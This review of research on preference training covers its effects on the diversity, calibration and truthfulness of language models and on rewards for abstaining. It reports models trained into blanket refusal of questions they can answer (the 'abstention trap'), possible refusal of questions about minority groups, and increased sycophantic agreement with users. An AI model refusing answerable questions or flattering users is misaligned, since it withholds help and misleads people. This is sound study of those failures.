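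They first compared Soft Preference Learning with raising the temperature of a DPO model, the usual way to get more varied output. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, and the output soon becomes nonsense. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. It was best in six of the nine when compared with more refined sampling methods, which exclude very improbable tokens.

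The method also improved calibration on two multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. DPO made the model more overconfident than the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. Increasing α reduced the calibration error below that of the supervised model, while accuracy stayed about the same. Better calibration could make it easier to decide when a model should abstain, but Slocum and colleagues did not test this.

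More variety made the model less accurate when it had only one attempt. On hard grade-school mathematics problems, a mild setting of Soft Preference Learning found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for DPO. But on easy problems, its first answer was right only 24 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for DPO. A user who asks a factual question once sees only the first answer. The quality measures for free text did not include factual accuracy, and one of the more varied answers that Slocum and colleagues print attributes a dubious quotation, with a page number, to the writer Frantz Fanon.

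*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes the training pairs. The method generates a pool of answers, scores them, and takes the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the most common of the low-scoring ones as the loser. When asked for random characters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. The method made the characters' names, birthplaces and occupations up to 45.6 percent more diverse than DPO did, and it increased the diversity of stories by 74.6 percent, with similar quality. However, it favours a rare answer only if that answer scores well, so if the reward model marks down the biography with Velin's hymns, the method won't choose it as the winner.

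### When the majority is right

Favouring the majority is useful if most disagreement consists of mistakes. Slocum and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, noting that the disagreement rate in their preference data was 37 percent and citing work that attributes much of the disagreement to random noise. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and measures disagreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers. The rate was lower for InstructGPT, whose annotators disagreed with one another about 27 percent of the time, according to Ouyang and colleagues.

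If each annotator independently has a 63 percent chance of choosing the true answer, a model that reproduced their choices would be wrong 37 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, with equal reference odds, a model trained in the standard way would be wrong only 0.5 percent of the time. Majority rule can therefore remove most falsehoods. But if 63 percent of annotators share a misconception and the other 37 percent know better, the trained model would give the true answer only 0.5 percent of the time.

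Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite a proof that comparisons between two answers can't show how preferences are distributed among different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. Some disagreement also comes from the question annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave a single overall judgement agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69 percent for helpfulness and 66.53 percent for safety. Asking separately whether a claim is true and whether the answer is pleasant to read might also remove some disagreement without discarding what any annotator knows.

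### Training that misses the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, but developers often stop training well before that point. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but argue that it can't remove the bias because training still moves the model towards a biased target. They also acknowledge that reward models are imperfect in practice, and that β may then help by correcting the scale of the reward models' scores.

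Real training can stay far from collapse, as GX-Chen and colleagues found for open-ended chat. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and counted how many meaningfully different answers it gave to each prompt. The average fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, differences well within the margin of error. Diversity of meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the answers, fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety in wording increased.

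In their experiment with 1 and 2, by contrast, training narrowed the answers more than the formula predicts. Both numbers earned the same reward, so a perfectly trained model would have kept the original odds between them. Yet almost every run ended with the model producing only one number, and not always the one the original model favoured. This is plausibly because a weak penalty does little to preserve the odds, so whichever number happens to come up more often early in training gets reinforced more often, and the imbalance grows. Training can therefore narrow a model's answers either less or more than the formula predicts.

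## Models compared before and after preference training

Researchers study the effects of preference training by asking a model the same questions at successive stages of training and comparing how often it is wrong and how much its answers vary.

### Whether training reduces falsehood

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it reported hallucination rates for three stages of training, combined across model sizes. On tasks that supply a text to work from, GPT-3 made up information 41 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples written by people cut the rate to 8 percent, but the reinforcement learning that followed raised it to 17 percent. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, SFT left GPT-3's score roughly unchanged, but after reinforcement learning the model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

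Kalai and colleagues noted that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after preference training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported an average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on part of MMLU of 0.7 percentage points before this training and 7.4 points after it. A developer who wanted the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below 75 percent would first have to correct for that gap.

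Truthfulness got worse in a later experiment with public data. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models (three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B) on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then applied either reinforcement learning or DPO. Accuracy fell in every model, by 25 percent on average, on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with 817 questions and four or five options each. Most of the drop occurred during SFT.

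The likely cause is the preference data, in which crowd workers chose answers for being helpful or harmless. Li and colleagues give an example of a comparison that they think harmed truthfulness, in which the user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States. The two answers are a question about what kind of candy the user means and a statement that the sales data are not public. Neither names a candy, so whichever one the worker prefers, the model learns to sound helpful without answering. Training also made the models much more likely to agree with the user. They endorsed fewer than 40 percent of a set of stereotyped statements before training and more than 80 percent afterwards.

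Contractors wrote the answers for InstructGPT's supervised stage, whereas a language model generated the Anthropic answers. The two results are therefore compatible. Preference training can reduce falsehood, but general-purpose preference data don't ensure that it will. The four models are also small and old by current standards, and a multiple-choice test doesn't let them abstain.

### Olmo 3 at every stage

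The evidence on range is more consistent. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF made a model's outputs more alike, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. The study did not establish which step of training was responsible, or whether the method or the data mattered more.

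*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines both questions using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The researchers tested 13 versions derived from the same base model, each with about 7 billion parameters.

Three of the versions belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. Another three versions form the Instruct line, which answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The remaining six models,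 called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programs, mathematics, misconceptions, instructions, stories and conversations about contested subjects. Each model gave 16 answers to each prompt. Karouzos and colleagues converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance between pairs of answers. Zero means all 16 say the same thing. The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11.

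This is how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The finished models varied their wording from one answer to the next. On story prompts, Think's wording became more varied, rising from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from zero to one, while its meaning became less varied, falling from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still chose its stories over the base model's 97 percent of the time. A user comparing two of the answers would probably notice the different phrasing before noticing how similar the stories were.

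Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early loss of variety in the Think line to its two teachers. A model that imitates a narrow set of sources becomes narrow itself, and even 2.3 million examples can be narrow if two related models wrote them all. The Instruct line supports this explanation. Its SFT stage started from the Think model that had already lost most of its variety, and retraining on broader data restored a median of 40 percent of the loss. However, the Instruct data also differed in format and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources. The broader data also made little difference to the final result, because DPO removed much of the restored variety and both lines finished with about a third of the base model's variety.

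RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but improved much less than Instruct and Think. Its six versions answered between 50 and 61 percent of grade-school mathematics questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. RL-Zero's variety may have survived partly because training had changed the model so little.

Written reasoning could also have narrowed the answers, so Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip it. They conclude that skipping it doesn't bring variety back, and that users can't restore variety that training has removed. Their measurements support this on most tasks, but not on the three summarization tasks, an exception they don't discuss. On the one that uses Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, and the judge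 preferred them to human-written ones only 13 percent of the time, down from 38 percent. Some of the recovered variety may therefore have consisted of bad summaries.

### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

A fall in variety is welcome if the missing answers were wrong. Suppose a base model, asked sixteen times for Marta Velin's year of birth, gives nine different years, while the trained model gives the right year every time. The trained model's answers are much less varied, but it has lost no knowledge.

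To separate this kind of loss from the harmful kind, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. They measured variety among all 16 answers and then among the correct ones alone. If training only removes errors, variety should fall among all the answers but stay the same among the correct ones. If it falls among the correct ones too, the model has also stopped giving some of its correct answers.

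The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in variety among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

| Task | Answers correct | Variety, all answers | Variety, correct answers | Loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
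| Geometry (MATH) | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety came from programs that didn't work, but on the other five tasks, most of the loss remained among correct answers.

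The summary by Karouzos and colleagues attributes somewhat lower shares of the loss to genuine narrowing for mathematics (57 to 64 percent) and for following instructions (83 percent). For MBPP, it gives 38 percent, but their measurements give 62 percent for Instruct and 65 percent for Think. The 38 percent is probably the share that came from removing errors. A separate comparison of the structure of correct programs also suggests substantial narrowing on MBPP. Between the base model and Instruct, structural variety fell from 0.93 to 0.69 on MBPP and stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

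This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the trade-off directly, but the base model and the trained model get different questions right, so it partly compares answers to different questions. The tasks are also a poor measure of knowledge. Two correct solutions to an algebra problem reach the same result, so a model that always uses the same method isn't leaving out any facts.

The instruction task is the most informative of the six because its prompts leave the content open. The program checks only requirements such as length or format, so many different answers can pass. Nine tenths of the variety lost on this task was lost from answers that passed. Questions with many valid answers, such as what Velin was known for, are more like this task than like algebra. But the program does not check whether answers are true, so some of the lost answers may have contained falsehoods.

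Training made the models more reliable at mathematics without removing their ability to find correct answers. The base model and Instruct each solved 95 percent of the grade-school problems at least once in 16 attempts. Taking the most frequent of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points because its answers were almost always the same.

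### When every sample agrees

Agreement between samples causes trouble for software that detects hallucinations by looking for disagreement. Such a detector asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Suppose that a model gives Velin's year of birth as 1841 four times, 1843 three times and 1850 three times. The entropy is 1.09, and the detector flags the answer as doubtful. If preference training makes the model say 1843 ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, whether she was born in 1843 or not.

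Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often this happens. A model gave ten answers to each TruthfulQA question, and Liu grouped together those that shared enough pairs of letters. On 200 questions, Qwen3-14B's ten answers all fell into one group 1 percent of the time before instruction and preference training, and 28.5 percent of the time afterwards. On the full set of 790 questions, the trained model's rate was 40 percent.

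Other models showed much less of it. After instruction or preference training, the rate was 5.5 percent for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 4 percent for Zephyr, 1 percent for Mistral-7B and 0.5 percent for Tulu 3. Zephyr and Tulu 3 both went through DPO, so DPO alone can't explain why Zephyr's rate was eight times Tulu 3's. Tulu 3 used more varied preference data, corrected for the tendency to favour long answers, and then went through further reinforcement learning.

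The rate of agreement also depends on the length of the answers. It fell from 32 to 8 percent in a 50-question test when Liu raised the limit on each answer from 40 to 200 tokens. Part of this drop reflects how the measure works, since longer answers have more room to differ in wording. But short factual questions, such as those about a date, call for short answers, where agreement is most common.

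Grouping answers by meaning gives far higher rates of agreement, but these rates are hard to trust. All ten answers agreed on 79 percent of questions for Qwen3-14B. Mistral-7B's rate was 1 percent when Liu compared letters, but 78 percent with one program for representing meaning and 92 percent with another. The two programs barely agreed on which questions produced more groups, with a correlation of 0.03. This probably means that at least one of them measures something else, although Liu takes it as independent confirmation that the answers are uniform. According to a model trained to recognize logical implication, answers in the same group implied each other only 19 percent of the time.

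The effect on detectors is clearer. Liu scored each detector by the probability that it assigns higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector based on disagreement assigns zero uncertainty to every question where all the answers agree, so it must score exactly 0.5 on those questions. Over all 790 questions, the entropy of the groups scored about 0.55.

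Another way to measure uncertainty is to look within a single answer. At each token, a model spreads its probability over possible continuations, and an even spread suggests uncertainty. The Zephyr models kept 66 percent of the base model's token-level uncertainty after preference training. With Qwen3-14B, this signal scored 0.60 on the questions where all ten answers agreed, which is weak but better than nothing. It scored 0.72 on grade-school mathematics.

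If training made a model consistent only where it was right, disagreement among its answers would become a better sign of error. But disagreement is a poor sign when the model is just as consistent about its mistakes, as it often is with misconceptions. Detectors based on disagreement scored between 0.62 and 0.64 when Mistral-7B gave answers of up to 200 tokens, so they still provide some information when answers are long enough to vary.

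### Which stage is responsible

Liu names DPO as the main cause of the loss of variety, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that nearly all of Think's loss happened during SFT. They disagree partly because Liu measures the share of questions whose answers all fall into one group. That share stays near zero until a model is close to complete uniformity, so it captures mainly the last part of a long decline. In the Zephyr models, it rose from zero to 1.5 percent after SFT (3 of 200 questions) and 4 percent after DPO (8 of 200).

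By contrast, Liu's average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 during SFT and to 8.01 during DPO, so the two stages contributed almost equally to the decline. In the Tulu 3 models, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 during SFT, but the later stages raised it to 9.31.

The order of the stages also matters. DPO removed little variety from Think because little remained after SFT. It removed more from Instruct, which still had more variety. Measuring each stage's separate effect would require an experiment that reorders the stages or omits one. RL-Zero omits two stages, but it uses automatic checks as its reward and includes no preference training.

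The mathematical argument that preference training favours the majority's answer therefore explains only some of the narrowing in real models. It doesn't apply to SFT, in which a model copies examples and has no reward to maximize. Replacing the KL penalty or changing DPO would not have prevented Think's 62 percent loss, which happened before either was applied.

### How much of the loss is harmless

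Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the lost variety was never useful. In their view, training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and produces longer answers that combine information a base model spreads across several. A trained model might mention Velin's school, her protest and her hymns every time, whereas the base model would mention one of them at random. Measures that compare whole answers would show a loss of variety, even though every user would now get all three facts.

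The measurements on Olmo 3 support the first part of this argument for HumanEval, but support it much less for the other five tasks with checkable answers. They can't settle the second part, because researchers would first have to split the answers into separate claims and count the different true claims across all 16 answers, before and after training.

The loss does look harmful on TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions. The base Olmo model's first answer was correct for 10 percent of questions, and Instruct's for 8 percent. At least one of 16 answers was correct for 28.5 percent of questions with the base model, but for only 19.6 percent with Instruct. Think's results were almost the same as Instruct's. Training thus reduced the share of questions with a correct answer among the 16, without making the first answer any more accurate. The scores are low for every model, which suggests strict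 marking, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, both finished models' answers were 78 percent less varied than the base model's. A judge model preferred the finished models' answers more than 90 percent of the time, but there is no answer key for judging how many of the missing answers were defensible. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect narrowing but do not identify which perspectives were lost.

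In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to measure something closer to differences between people. They had models simulate a population and compared how much answers varied within one simulated person and between different ones. In one test, 150 simulated people each named a colour for 199 words, twice. Real people's answers differ more from other people's than from their own earlier ones, by 15.8 units on the researchers' scale. This gap was much smaller in every model, and about half a unit smaller in models with preference training than in comparable models without it.

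The other test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate whether a population shared one understanding of each word. For human participants, the probability of more than one understanding was 43 percent for animals and 69 percent for American politicians. The probability was much lower for most of the models, and preference training lowered it by another 8 percentage points on average. It did not have this effect on the Gemma models in at least some settings. The models also showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

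Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of models, but only one pair, Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, differed by training on human preferences. The base Llama-2 gave so many invalid answers that they had to exclude it from both tests. Their usable comparisons therefore all involve preferences supplied by AI models, so the narrowing they found can't show what human annotators would have rewarded.

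## Experiments that reward a model for declining to answer

If right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess, penalizing wrong answers should teach them to abstain. Ordinary training seems to discourage abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a test across 20 datasets in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse at abstaining, on average over two pairs of models. Since 2025, several groups have trained models with a penalty for errors. In some experiments the penalty removes most errors with little downside, and in others the model stops answering entirely.

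### The penalty rule

The usual rule gives one point for a correct answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one, and gives zero for abstaining. It is the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, written in terms of the penalty instead of the confidence target. Answering scores p − (1 − p)λ points on average, where p is the model's probability of being right, so it beats abstaining exactly when

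$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50 percent for λ = 1, 75 percent for λ = 3 and about 82 percent for λ = 4.5.

Some experiments instead fix the penalty for a wrong answer at one point and vary a, the reward for abstaining. Answering then earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it beats abstaining only when p is above a threshold of (1 + a)/2. Setting a = 0.5 gives the same threshold as λ = 3.

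All these experiments grade answers against an answer key, often using a second language model to judge whether they match, and none has annotators compare two answers. The reward therefore tracks the truth as well as the key does. This makes the experiments a clean test of the incentive but restricts them to questions with a recorded answer. They can't show whether annotators would prefer an honest "I don't know" to a fluent made-up answer.

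### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the rule with λ = 1. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so it never scores above the average and falls below it whenever the group contains a correct answer. As a result, the model soon stops abstaining. With the three-way reward, abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one.

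They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions from a factual benchmark called CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages when the models had no documents to consult:

| Training | Llama: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen: correct | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
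| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 21.8% | 62.5% | 15.7% |
| "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL reduced Llama's wrong answers by 32.6 points and its correct answers by 1.1 points. Qwen's correct answers fell by 4.1 points, or almost a fifth. The losses are larger when compared with right-or-wrong training, which shows how many correct answers the same kind of training can produce when nothing rewards abstaining. Against that baseline, Llama lost 5.7 points and Qwen lost 10.

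The "I don't know" labels come from an older method, R-Tuning. The developer asks the model each training question many times (256 in this study), relabels the questions it never gets right with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the labels. The tendency to abstain can spread well beyond the training questions. The model trained on these labels abstained on 91.3 percent of grade-school mathematics problems and solved 2.4 percent, whereas the TruthRL model solved 84.6 percent.

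Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while giving Llama documents to consult. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors on CRAG by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced errors by only another 3.6 points, while correct answers fell by 6.1 points, so the model lost more correct answers than errors.

### Collapse into refusal

Other groups found that similar rewards could make a model abstain on every question. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with TruthRL's reward on batches of 64 questions soon abstained on everything. The paper attributes this to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always favour abstaining. Once every response is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model can't learn from them. *KARL* calls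 this the "abstention trap".

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". A wrong answer cost one point, and they tried four rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen 4B: correct | wrong | abstained |
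|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7 to 78 percent abstention is too large to be chance. The jump came when the threshold rose above the model's average accuracy. Before training, Granite got 46.8 percent right when it had to answer, so answering everything gains points at a threshold of 37.5 percent and loses them at 50 percent. Qwen got 67.5 percent right, which is above the highest threshold, and it kept answering. However, compared with the untrained model that had to answer, the highest reward reduced Qwen's errors by 22 percentage points and its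 correct answers by 19.5.

The same pattern appears in grade-school mathematics. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) started with a small model that got 70.1 percent of its answers right. At that accuracy, answering every problem breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 2.34. With a penalty four times as large, the model abstained on at least 99 percent of problems, including ones it had always solved before. It should have kept answering those, because at that penalty answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above about 90 percent. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94 percent of problems. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that a model can avoid collapsing into abstention under a slightly too harsh reward if its accuracy improves before it stops answering.

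The most extreme result comes from a model that searches Wikipedia before answering questions that require several facts. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave the model one point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a small fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of 0.05, refusing is the better choice only when the chance of answering correctly is below 5 percent. Yet the model refused 99.9 percent of questions and answered none correctly. With no reward for refusing, it answered 49.3 percent correctly and about 49 percent wrongly.

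The model's starting point made a large difference. When the researchers first trained it to imitate 5,000 worked searches by a stronger model, a refusal reward of 0.2 led to 48.8 percent correct answers, about 27 percent wrong answers and 23.9 percent refusals. A model that hasn't had this training often fails when it searches and can collect the refusal reward without searching, so it has little opportunity to learn that searching can earn a higher reward.

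Training can also fail in the opposite way, by producing a model that never abstains. On harder mathematics problems with free-form answers, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03 percent of the time before training, even though the instructions allowed it. It never abstained after reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen responses that a model already produces. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it to imitate a set of answers in which a random 30 percent had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39 percent of the problems, answered 35 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong.

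### Why the gate sticks shut

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can carry a model far past the threshold. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability

$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where v is a number that training adjusts. Suppose that answering a question is worth m points on average, and that v₀ is the gate's value in the reference model. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then pushes v in proportion to

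$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

Inside the brackets, m is the push from the reward, and the other term is the KL penalty's pull back towards the reference model. The factor in front multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.01 when it answers one question in a hundred, and 0.0001 when it answers one in ten thousand. As the model answers less often, the reward provides less signal about which questions are worth answering, and the penalty that should keep the model near its old behaviour weakens at the same rate.

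This alone wouldn't make a model stop answering questions it can answer. If every question had its own gate, each gate would settle at v₀ + m/β, so with a small β the model would answer exactly when answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining. Che and colleagues prove that a collapse requires three conditions together: answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited signal of confidence so that closing the gate for one closes it for others, and the model must abstain during training.

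They simulated a model that would be right 90 percent of the time on half of its questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest. The penalty determines what an answer is worth:

| λ | Threshold | Answer that is 90% likely to be right | Answer that is 20% likely to be right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.80 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.60 | −2.20 | −0.80 |
| 4.5 | 82% | +0.45 | −3.40 | −1.48 |

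At λ = 1, answering every question still yields a net gain, and the simulated model did not collapse. At λ = 4.5, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones by more than seven to one, which closes the shared gate. The simulated model then answered nothing, even when its confidence signal was good enough for the ideal policy to answer 46.9 percent of questions.

The KL penalty does little to stop a model from declining every question. If the reference model answers 88 percent of the time, moving to no answers at all produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which is a penalty of 0.02 points at β = 0.01. At λ = 4.5, declining every question lets the simulated model avoid a loss of roughly 1.3 points per question. A developer may also miss the problem, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero throughout the collapse.

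GRPO further distorts the incentive by dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the size of the penalty cancels out and only its sign remains. Training then proceeds as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose. With a nominal λ of 4.5, this rewards the model for answering when its confidence is between 50 and 82 percent, although it should abstain in that range. The same cancellation may explain why 0.05 points were enough to ruin the search model. In a group of failures and refusals, a reward of 0.05 reinforces refusing as strongly as a reward of 1.

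Che and colleagues then tested real models on trivia. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, and restricted its first token to either "answer" or "refuse". On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so training had left its knowledge of these questions largely intact but would have kept users from receiving the answers.

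A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. After 8,000 steps, the reward's measured push on the collapsed model was zero, and the KL penalty's pull was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, although that model started out more cautious, answering only 51 percent of the questions it could answer. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Few developers would continue a run for that long without seeing improvement, and even after the recovery its average probability of answering was only 0.65.

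The theory fits TruthRL only partly. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL uses λ = 1, where GRPO's cancellation changes nothing, and that answering everything may not have lost points on its training questions. That is plausible for Llama with documents, which already gave more correct answers than wrong ones. But Qwen without documents gave far more wrong answers than correct ones and still answered a third of the CRAG questions after training. TruthRL also lets models phrase a refusal freely, which Che and colleagues didn't test. Their forced choice on the first token may make the gate unusually easy to shut.

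### Rewards that depend on the question

KARL tries to avoid the trap by changing the reward according to whether the model seems to know the answer. If at least one response in the group is correct, abstaining costs one point, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns one point. Training starts with a stage in which half the questions use the plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

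| Training | Llama: correct | wrong | abstained | Qwen: correct | wrong | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Models trained with KARL gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than untrained models, which supports the claim of Gao and colleagues that it cuts errors without sacrificing accuracy. But compared with right-or-wrong training, KARL lowered Llama's share of correct answers by 13.6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 27. This trade-off arose in the second stage of training. When Gao and colleagues left that stage out, Llama gave 50.6 percent correct and 31.4 percent wrong answers, so the stage removed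 about one correct answer for every two errors.

KARL also allows more guessing than the standard rule. If a model gets Velin's year of birth right one time in five, a group of eight responses has an 83 percent chance of including at least one correct answer, in which case KARL penalizes abstaining. Under the standard rule with λ = 1, the same model should abstain. Some of KARL's extra correct answers may therefore come from a lower threshold for answering rather than a better estimate of what the model knows.

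Zhang, Fan and colleagues set a separate refusal reward for each question when training their search model. They measure how often an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly, raise that success rate to a power γ, and subtract the result from one. If the success rate is 30 percent, γ = 1 gives a refusal reward of 0.7, so the model should refuse, while γ = 0.2 gives about 0.21, so it should try to answer. Training also lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more often than expected.

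With γ = 0.2 and the same initial training on worked searches, the model answered 52.9 percent of questions correctly and about 28 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 19.2 percent. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 had produced a similar number of errors but a correct-answer rate four percentage points lower. Without the initial training, the method still gave 45.9 percent correct answers and 24.6 percent refusals, whereas a fixed reward had led to collapse.

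This design rewards the model most for refusing questions on the subjects it knows least about. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that the model may therefore refuse more questions about minority cultures and under-represented groups. For example, it could earn a high reward for refusing a question about the tenants of Velin's district only because it had read little about them, and it would learn to refuse that question even if a longer search could find the answer.

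### Scoring a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

A model with probability q of being right earns its highest average score when its reported confidence c equals q, so it does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The developer sets the confidence threshold for showing an answer only when the model goes into use. If the model reports 80 percent confidence in Velin's year of birth, a quiz program could show the answer and an encyclopedia could withhold it. The model can't get stuck declining every question during training, because it always answers and every answer produces a training signal.

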